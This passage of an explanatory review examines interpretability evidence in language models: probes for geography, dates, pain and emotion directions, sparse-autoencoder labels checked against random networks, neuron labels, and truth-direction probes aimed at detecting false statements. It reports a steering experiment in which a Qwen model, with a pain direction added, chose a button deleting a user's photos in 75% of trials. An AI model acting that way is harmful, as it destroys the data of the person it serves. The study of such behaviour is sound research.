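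Averaging is a crude way to represent a name, because "Los" begins many other names and a person may share a surname with hundreds of others. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns static vectors for both words and Wikipedia articles. An article's vector, called an entity vector, carries the associations of a single place or person. The next table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have entity vectors. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model that Gurnee and Tegmark had also studied.

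| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

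The entity vectors' R² is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's on year of death and about 0.1 lower on places. The language models have much smaller median errors on places. Llama-2's median error is 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors. Pythia's median error is less than half that of the entity vectors, although their R² on places is about the same. This can happen because R² is based on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong side of the world can cancel out better precision everywhere else.

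The entity vectors also have two advantages. Each one is already tied to a specific place or person, which a language model has to work out from the name, and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof, which seems right. They show that fixed associations are enough for an R² of 0.8 once it is clear which entity the name refers to.

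To find out what a probe might be detecting, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors were most similar to those of the names of places further east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to words linked to American universities and cities, such as "ucla" and "anaheim". The southern words included "dengue", a tropical disease. The similarity of a single word to the place names can correlate with their latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of these words gives a coordinate.

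Even the spelling of a name contains a lot of this information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained probes on counts of two-to-four-letter sequences in the same names, without any language model or word vectors. These probes reached an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.60 for historical figures. One likely reason is that about a quarter of the world places had a state or province in their name, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg calculated that Llama-2-7B, with an R² of 0.88 on world places, covers about 70% of the distance between the spelling score and a perfect score ((0.88 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61)).

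The results were different for New York City, where spelling alone scored 0.33 because many names include boroughs or numbers. Llama-2 scored 0.22 in its 7B version and 0.36 in its 70B version. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that the 70B model's higher score might mean that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. Garg's result removes most of the support for this, because 0.36 is within the margin of error of the spelling score.

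Garg concludes that Llama-2's activations contain information about world places that is missing from their names. This is compatible with Barenholtz's results, because a place's name often doesn't indicate its country, but the country is easy to infer from the words that usually surround the name. The activations could therefore be more informative than spelling largely because they contain information about the country.

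### A predictor that uses only the country

Barenholtz used a group-mean oracle to test how much of the score the country can explain. This predictor receives each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's training places. The invented example below has six test cities in three countries, whose training cities have average latitudes of 60, 40 and 20.

| City | Country | True latitude | Country mean | Right country, wrong order |
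|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arn | Northland | 57 | 60 | 63 |
| Bex | Northland | 63 | 60 | 57 |
| Cole | Midland | 37 | 40 | 43 |
| Dunn | Midland | 43 | 40 | 37 |
| Elm | Southland | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| Fay | Southland | 23 | 20 | 17 |

The mean latitude of the six cities is 40. Always guessing 40 gives squared errors of 289, 529, 9, 9, 529 and 289, which total 1,654. The country means are each off by 3 degrees, so their squared errors total 6 × 9 = 54 and their R² is 1 − 54/1,654 = 0.967. But they contain no information about which of two cities in a country is further north. The last column reverses that order in every country, and its R² is still 1 − 216/1,654 = 0.87.

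A linear probe can produce the country means if the activation has one direction for each country. It computes 60 × Northland + 40 × Midland + 20 × Southland, where each name stands for 1 if the city is in that country and 0 otherwise. Gurnee and Tegmark had worried about this possibility.

On the real data, the country-mean predictor reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any version of Llama-2. For historical figures, the century of death alone gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, because a century is a small part of the nearly 2,800 years the dates span. An R² of 0.9 is therefore no evidence that Llama-2 represents anything finer than countries or centuries, though these scores don't prove that it represents only those.

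Evidence of a finer map has to come from the order of places within a country, which the country's average position can't predict. Barenholtz measured this by subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and true positions, then correlating the results. For latitude and longitude, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.24 for Llama-2, 0.25 and 0.11 for the entity vectors, and 0.07 and 0.05 for averaged GloVe vectors. Llama-2 is clearly the best of these, but its ordering is weak for something that is supposed to work like a map. Nothing Barenholtz tested ordered the historical figures well within centuries, where the correlations were 0.12 for Llama-2 and 0.14 for the entity vectors.

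Barenholtz then replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for all places in the same country. This removes all ordering within countries, but it raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The same step with centuries raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. Some of the improvement comes from using each item's true country or century, which corrects cases where the probe had put an item in the wrong one. Still, Llama-2's ordering within countries and centuries evidently adds little to its scores.

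Llama-2's activations contain more detail than these probes recover. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear function of the country could predict from the activations, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its R² was at most 0.01, so country membership had accounted for nearly all of the original score. But the new probe ordered places within countries much better than the old one, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably fit mainly the large differences between countries, since those dominate the squared error. Static vectors also explain part of the ordering within countries, because removing what they could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. The remaining correlations are better evidence for a map than the score of 0.9 that first drew attention to Llama-2.

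Tens of thousands of known facts can therefore be repetitions of far fewer coarse facts. The test places had 273 country labels, and the test figures died in 29 centuries. Once a probe has learned that French places are near 47 degrees north, each extra French town is mostly another check that the activation encodes the town's country. The extra towns make R² more precise without making it a better test of whether the model has a map.

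Control tasks don't reveal this problem. The control that Liétard and colleagues used shuffles the coordinates, which scatters each country's places across the world, so a probe that reads only the country also does badly on it. That probe therefore does much better on the real coordinates than on the shuffled ones, just as a part-of-speech probe that reads a confounder has high selectivity.

### Holding out whole continents

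A probe that has learned only a list of countries and their positions should fail on a part of the world that was missing from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark's test kept neighbouring countries in the training data, so a probe trained without Portugal could place Portuguese locations near Spain because the two countries share many associations. Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, one at a time.

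Over all five continents, every representation predicted location worse than always guessing the mean. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, down from 0.89 for both under a random split. When the Americas were missing from training, its median error in longitude was about 152 degrees, compared with 8 degrees under the random split. GloVe did worse than Llama-2, at −0.52 for latitude and −0.89 for longitude. Entity vectors did better than Llama-2 on latitude, at −0.03, but slightly worse on longitude, at −0.68.

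This failure is weaker evidence against a map than it first appears. Without the Americas, the training data contain hardly any places between the Azores and the central Pacific, so a linear probe has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes it was trained on. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, which a straight line can't fit. Even if the model has an accurate internal globe, the probe might fail to convert its positions into longitudes. The result still removes one argument for a map, because the probes' success on new cities doesn't extend to new continents.

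Dates gave a slightly better result. Barenholtz divided the years of death into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out one period at a time. Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors all scored below zero. The language models therefore seem to capture something about the order of periods that the static vectors don't, although Llama-2's score is far below the 0.78 it reached with a random split.

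Barenholtz says that these results don't show that language models lack world models. Llama-2's advantage could come from a more refined use of word associations or from a different kind of structure, and the experiments can't fully separate the two. The largest model compared was Llama-2-7B, and a larger one might do better within countries or on unseen continents. Barenholtz recommends testing places whose described location differs from what their names would suggest, because a model that tracks the description would give a different answer from one that relies on the name's associations.

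Newer studies still use weaker checks. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) build a time direction by subtracting the vectors of late texts from those of early ones, then rank other texts by their projection onto it. They treat this order as further evidence of grounded representations. For newspaper articles, their control builds the direction from texts chosen at random rather than by date. This can rule out chance but not word associations, because choosing texts at random would also remove any consistent difference in vocabulary between early and late articles.

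### Pain and emotion directions

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two claims about emotional concepts. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pain direction in 25 language models. They averaged activations over sentences about physical pain, grief, humiliation and similar experiences, then subtracted the average for control sentences about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other subjects. On held-out sentences in natural language, the direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. Barenholtz reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences with averaged static vectors.

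In the language models, the direction seemed specific to pain because its average cosine with the fear direction was only 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The static vectors also reproduced this result. But the controls included the fear sentences, so subtracting the controls removed much of what pain and fear have in common. With only neutral sentences as controls, the cosine rose to 0.58 in the language models and to between 0.54 and 0.61 in the static vectors.

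In a revised version of their study, Tagliabue and colleagues responded with their own static-vector tests. They compared conversations in which a user insults or manipulates the model with conversations in which the user is suffering. In the language models, the average projection onto the pain direction was 1.03 standard deviations higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering. In four sets of static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. This is good evidence that the direction responds to more than averaged vocabulary. It's weaker evidence that the direction represents the model's own pain, since the two sets of conversations also describe different kinds of harm. When Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote some of the insults so that users insulted themselves instead, the projection's rise above neutral conversations shrank by about half.

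The other claim concerns Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's researchers found 171 representations of emotion concepts in the model and reported that these influence its outputs. The researchers derived the representations from stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used stories another researcher had generated with the same instructions. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Banning the word "desperate" still leaves the words that usually accompany desperation, such as those about arrest or losing a job.

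These comparisons can't reproduce or refute the causal findings, because static vectors don't generate text and so have no behaviour to change. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the activations of a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B while it chose between a button that would delete the user's photos and one that would do nothing. The model chose to delete the photos in 75% of trials, compared with 13% when they added a random direction of the same length and 0% when they added nothing. The direction affects the model's choices, but its meaning remains uncertain. Tagliabue and colleagues also asked the model which button was better to press and, separately, which was worse. With the pain direction added, it named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, so they don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

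## Labels for sparse autoencoder features

In the cases so far, researchers started with a concept, such as latitude or pain, and looked for a direction to match it. A sparse autoencoder instead finds thousands of directions without labels, and researchers then try to work out what each one stands for. The known facts are the places in a text where a direction is active, and a label passes the check if it predicts those places.

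A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that breaks each activation x down into a few parts. Leaving out a constant, it approximates x by a weighted sum of stored directions,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

in which almost all the weights z are zero. One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the weights from the activation. The other half, the decoder, stores the directions and adds them up. Training adjusts both halves so that the sum comes close to x while only a few weights differ from zero. A direction together with its weight is a feature, and the feature is active on a token when its weight is above zero. In the ideal case, the activation for "Matterhorn" would break down into features for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". But the training only rewards an accurate sum with few parts, so the features need not match any human concept.

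### How a language model labels a feature

A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels.

1. Run a large body of text through the network and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model the passages in which one feature is most active, and ask for a short description. This is the label.
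3. Give a language model the label and some other passages, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the record.

Researchers score the predictions in several ways. In simulation, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use one of two tests that take less. In detection, the model identifies which passages contain a token on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens.

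### Sensible labels from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, examined whether a good label score requires a network that has learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

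- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training;
- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same kind of random model, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start and end of the computation;
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random list in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

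They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model, results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The test distinguished trained from random versions better in small models. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model had relatively low scores, and the gap to the trained model narrowed as size increased. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic (2023), in which label scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

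Some labels described a meaning that the feature's activating passages didn't share. In the 6.9B model at step 0, the passages that most strongly activated one feature all contained the word "trainers". One was about coaches at a tennis club, another about training simulators and a third about Asics shoes, but the label began with "Nouns denoting people who train others". A feature in another random version was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and its label described people or entities with authority over something.

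A wrong label of this kind can still get a high score. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "trainers", and its label is "people who train others". The test has 50 passages that contain the word and 50 random ones that don't. If 40 of the first 50 use it to mean people, the scoring model can find those 40 and reject nearly all the random passages, scoring about 90% accuracy. Passages about coaches and instructors would reveal the mistake, because the label fits them but the feature is inactive, but random text rarely includes such passages.

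### How random weights preserve words

A random network still has a fixed embedding for each token, and the untrained baselines for part-of-speech probes showed that a word's identity remains recoverable in later layers. Random embeddings with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so an autoencoder can easily give a common word its own feature. The control removes the fixed embeddings, so the same word never has the same embedding twice.

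The size of the autoencoder probably matters too. Heap and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation has entries, which gives 262,144 features for the largest Pythia model and 32,768 for the smallest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger autoencoder has room for a separate feature for every token. They suggest that features become more specific as autoencoders grow, which would help explain why the random versions caught up in the larger models.

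Random weights can preserve more than single words. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists which few of many possible items are present and D contains a direction for each. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still look for the same few items. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with such a step on artificial data and found that it kept this sparse structure and might even strengthen it. Its outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs had no such structure. They leave open whether random language models mainly preserve the structure of text or add some of their own.

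Many labels for random networks may therefore be correct. If a feature is labeled "the word 'papers'" and is active on that word, the label correctly describes that activity. But the score is not evidence that training gave the network a concept.

### A test with known features

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they can't check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations with known features. Each activation had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 directions from a fixed set of 3,200. They trained four types of autoencoder on them, setting the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

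When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of them, BatchTopK, found only three directions with a cosine above 0.8. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts. TopK's advantage may be specific to artificial data, since it did not stand out on real activations.

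On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three partly random kinds. The first has fixed, random decoder directions. In the second, the decoder directions start random, and each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction during training. The third has fixed, random encoder weights, so training can change only the decoder and the thresholds at which features become active. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of 26 in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

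| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing with one feature measures how accurately the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where chance accuracy is 0.5. Causal editing swaps features between names. After a successful swap from Tokyo to Paris, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

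Korznikov and colleagues tested the labels by asking GPT-4o-mini which of 100 passages activated a feature, when half of them did. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with a nearly random decoder. They conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that the usual scores can't show that features are meaningful.

A label describes when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Training could change the whole encoder in the version that scored 0.88, so its matching label score is weaker evidence against the test than it seems. The random encoder is the fairer baseline for labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The test therefore seems to detect when a feature's activity is random.

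The decoder is also less random than "near random" suggests. If r is a random starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the constrained directions have almost no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but a partial match is easy. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with f. The probing score fell to 0.637 and the causal editing score to 0.681, still not far below the fully trained scores.

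Across two models and several layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing, and in 20 of 30 for causal editing, though the gaps were often small.

### Averages and individual features

Both groups criticize only the scores. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". Heap and colleagues likewise leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones. The average score over 100 features can be the same for a network full of word detectors and for one with many abstract concepts.

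To tell these apart, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. Their measure was the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the activity on each token. A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but tended to stay low in random models.

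The informative features have both high entropy and an accurate label. High entropy alone is not enough, because the control also had it and its labels were useless. The trained version of the largest Pythia model had such informative features, whereas in the random versions the labels generally got worse as entropy rose. This is the best evidence in the study that some labels describe something the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend measures of abstractness such as entropy, along with routine tests on random networks, but they consider entropy only a rough proxy. A feature that responds to "trainer", "Trainer" and "trainers" would have higher entropy than one that responds only to "trainer", without being much more abstract.

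Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone who introduces a new type of autoencoder should train all three partly random versions on the same data, repeat the runs where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately. This would improve comparisons between methods, but a researcher who relies on one label still needs passages chosen to separate it from its likely confounders. Texts about coaches that never use the word "trainers" are one example of such passages.

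### Labels on single neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic's 2023 study gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In an early comparison, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, labels for autoencoder features scored higher than labels for single neurons or random directions.

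In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activity and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic appeared to have unrelated jobs, but in many of the seemingly unrelated cases it was detecting that "boat" came next.

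That explanation may well be right, but a judge who can look for hidden connections will also find some by chance. The 90% would be more informative if compared with the result of the same audit, using the same standard for "related", on a randomly initialised Qwen3-32B. Cammarata's summary of the evidence does not include that comparison.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tests labels more directly on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Labels for single-word detectors could also do well on this test. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its values with ones predicted from its description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the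 damage that could be repaired. An untrained network can't serve as a baseline here because it has no useful predictions to damage. The paper also uses random directions as a baseline for its analysis of what neurons compute, but this compares neurons with other directions and doesn't measure what training contributed.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which connects prompts that otherwise seem unrelated. Its automatic label, based on when it is active, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at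 once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They mainly test their interpretations by intervening, either switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. These interventions are better evidence about what neurons do than a label score, but they don't show how often someone reading an untrained network's neurons in the same way would find a sensible concept. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector even before training, so consistency alone is not a sign of learning.

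*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons chosen partly by their automatic labels generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A keyword search uses the same information as the single-word features of a random network, so the neurons' better performance is evidence that they respond to more than particular words.

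## Truth directions trained on true and false statements

A reliable truth direction could reveal when a model states something false. The known facts needed to find one are plentiful, since anyone can write true and false sentences about cities or chemical elements. But the true sentences usually differ from the false ones in other ways too, and probes have often detected those differences instead of truth.

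### Six topics and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected language models to track truth because doing so helps them predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer will probably go on to call this an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" they are more likely to discuss other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later reproduced this effect in a one-layer toy transformer. In its training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and then, more slowly, learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions.

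Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For the first five topics, they made each true sentence from one row of a table of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". For a false sentence, they took the value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a probe with three hidden layers on five topics and tested it on the sixth. On average, the probe classified 71% of the sentences correctly for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. The same kind of probe reached only 54% on BERT's representations, which is close to guessing.

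A probe's success on a new topic does not establish that it has found a general representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that the probes failed on sentences containing "not". Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at roughly 20% in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025).

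Marks and Tegmark then wrote simpler sentences from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and a negated version of each. They also used translations of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers. In the larger Llama-2 models, the representations of true and false sentences within each set formed clearly separate groups. But at layer 12 of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for plain city sentences was roughly at right angles to the direction for negated ones. They suggested that models of this size may represent something less abstract than truth, such as a "close association" between two names, and that larger models represent truth itself.

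### Two names that go together

The table shows how association and truth can differ. The first number is +1 if the two names are associated and −1 if they aren't. The second is +1 for "is" and −1 for "is not".

| Sentence | Association | Wording | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Beijing is in Peru | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in China | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in Peru | −1 | −1 | +1 |

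Truth is the product of the other two columns, wording and association. In plain sentences wording is always +1, so truth equals association, and a probe that measures association has an AUC of 1. In negated sentences wording is −1, so truth is the opposite of association, and the same probe has an AUC of 0. On an equal mix of the two, its AUC is 0.5.

Azaria and Mitchell made statements false by swapping in a value from another row of a table. This also separates two things that go together, so whether a statement is true almost perfectly matches whether the things it mentions are associated. Testing on a new topic doesn't remove this confounder, since hydrogen and its atomic number are associated in the same way as a city and its country.

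A sentence's likelihood follows the same pattern. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gave it was 0.85 for plain city sentences but −0.63 for negated ones. For the Spanish translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

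Plain and negated sentences together make a much harder test. If we plot association on one axis and wording on the other, the four sentences in the table are the corners of a square, with the true ones on one diagonal and the false ones on the other. No straight line can separate the true pair from the false pair, as with the four points in the discussion of Cover's theorem. A linear probe therefore can't get all four right by adding up separate readings of association and wording. If a probe does get all four right, the network must already have combined the two, although perhaps only as a by-product of something else.

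A little algebra also explains the right angle that Marks and Tegmark found. Suppose the activation contains a vector g multiplied by truth and a vector p multiplied by association. In plain sentences the two multipliers are equal, so the direction from false to true is g + p. In negated sentences they have opposite signs, so the direction is g − p. Projecting one onto the other gives

(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|².

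If association is the stronger signal, the directions found from plain and negated sentences are more than 90 degrees apart, and a probe trained on plain sentences tends to get negated ones backwards. If the signals are equally strong, the directions are at right angles. If truth is stronger, the probe transfers to negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in Llama-2-13B, where the directions were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in later layers.

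Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the same change in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 on, probes trained on plain city sentences were nearly perfect on held-out sentences of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10 their AUC on the negated sentences was about 0, so they ranked almost every true sentence below the false ones. In the middle layers they did well on both kinds of sentence.

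They then compared a general truth direction with one that works on plain sentences and reverses on negated ones, as an association direction would. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12 the two directions were equal, at about 0.33 each, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. A researcher who probed layer 7 with only plain sentences, however many, would have scored almost perfectly but still had the wrong mapping.

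Interventions can have the same confounder. Marks and Tegmark asked Llama-2-13B whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true. Replacing the activation at the end of the sentence moved the model's answer towards "TRUE", so they hypothesised that the model stores the statement's truth there. However, Toronto is also more closely associated with Canada than Chicago is, so the replacement changes association as well as truth. Making the same swap in a negated sentence would separate the two, because Toronto would then make the statement false.

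### How far a truth direction reaches

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and attribute the failure on negations to weaker models, not to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the version of that model trained to follow instructions.

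More capable models evidently do better, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold. They also probed each model at only one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Some of the failures may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than the lack of a consistent truth direction in the model.

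As a baseline, Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained the probes on sentences about animals. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes clearly had not created the separation by themselves. But the baseline can't show whether the probes detect truth or association in the trained model, because a model with random weights has learned neither.

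Their probes also helped somewhat in identifying correct answers to questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions correctly 55% of the time, and the answers that a probe classified as true were correct 64% of the time. The probe accepted about 80% of the answers, which implies that only about 20% of those it rejected were correct. The probe was trained only on simple statements, so association within one sentence template can't fully explain this result. However, a correct answer may still be more strongly associated with its question than a wrong one. By contrast, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that Azaria and Mitchell's probe does not generalise well to statements that a language model generated.

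Azizian and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven sets of questions on general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on any one of three factual sets also worked on the other two, but most other combinations of training and test sets failed. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal.

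That description is too strong. Random directions in a space this large have a cosine close to 0, so two probes with a cosine of 0.4 have a lot in common. The tilt that logistic regression introduces can also make probes for different tasks point in different directions, even if the model has a single truth direction. Azizian and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that even the best combination of the directions for six tasks did worse on the seventh task than a probe trained on that task.

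How well a probe transfers also depends on the difficulty of the task. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 25, probes trained on plain facts worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on this counting task reached an AUC of 0.82, while one trained on a version with two cities reached 0.57 on the longer lists. The information was therefore available to a linear probe, but along a different direction. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also gave a direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question.

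Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, got better transfer by removing a confounder from the labels. A model's correct answers may differ from its wrong ones in length or phrasing, and a probe can learn those differences. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong answers had the label "appropriate", so length and phrasing carried no information about the label.

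The probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others. Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one test set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, conventional probes did slightly better on the original questions (0.77 against 0.76) but worse on the new ones (0.65 against 0.74, and 0.54 against 0.65). We would expect this if the conventional probes had learned features specific to the first set. But the two methods also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

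Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal, because probes with hidden layers usually beat linear ones. Their labels make this conclusion hard to judge, because whether "True" is appropriate depends on the product of the answer's correctness and the added word, just as truth depends on the product of association and wording. A linear probe could therefore fail at this task even if the model had a perfect direction for correctness.

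Much of the disagreement between studies arises because they change different things between training and testing. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated some of these changes using 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote them in four styles, from textbook prose to slang. A probe trained on the textbook style lost about 0.10 of AUC on the other styles, and probes tested on new medical specialties lost about 0.03. On questions from two other collections, the losses were 0.12 and 0.21. The probe had probably learned something about how the first collection was put together, because question format didn't account for the larger loss.

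### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these tests rely on each statement being either true or false for the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a researcher can look up whether Bissau is in Congo, but a model may never have learned anything about Bissau. In that case, the label "false" is factually correct but doesn't describe what the model knows.

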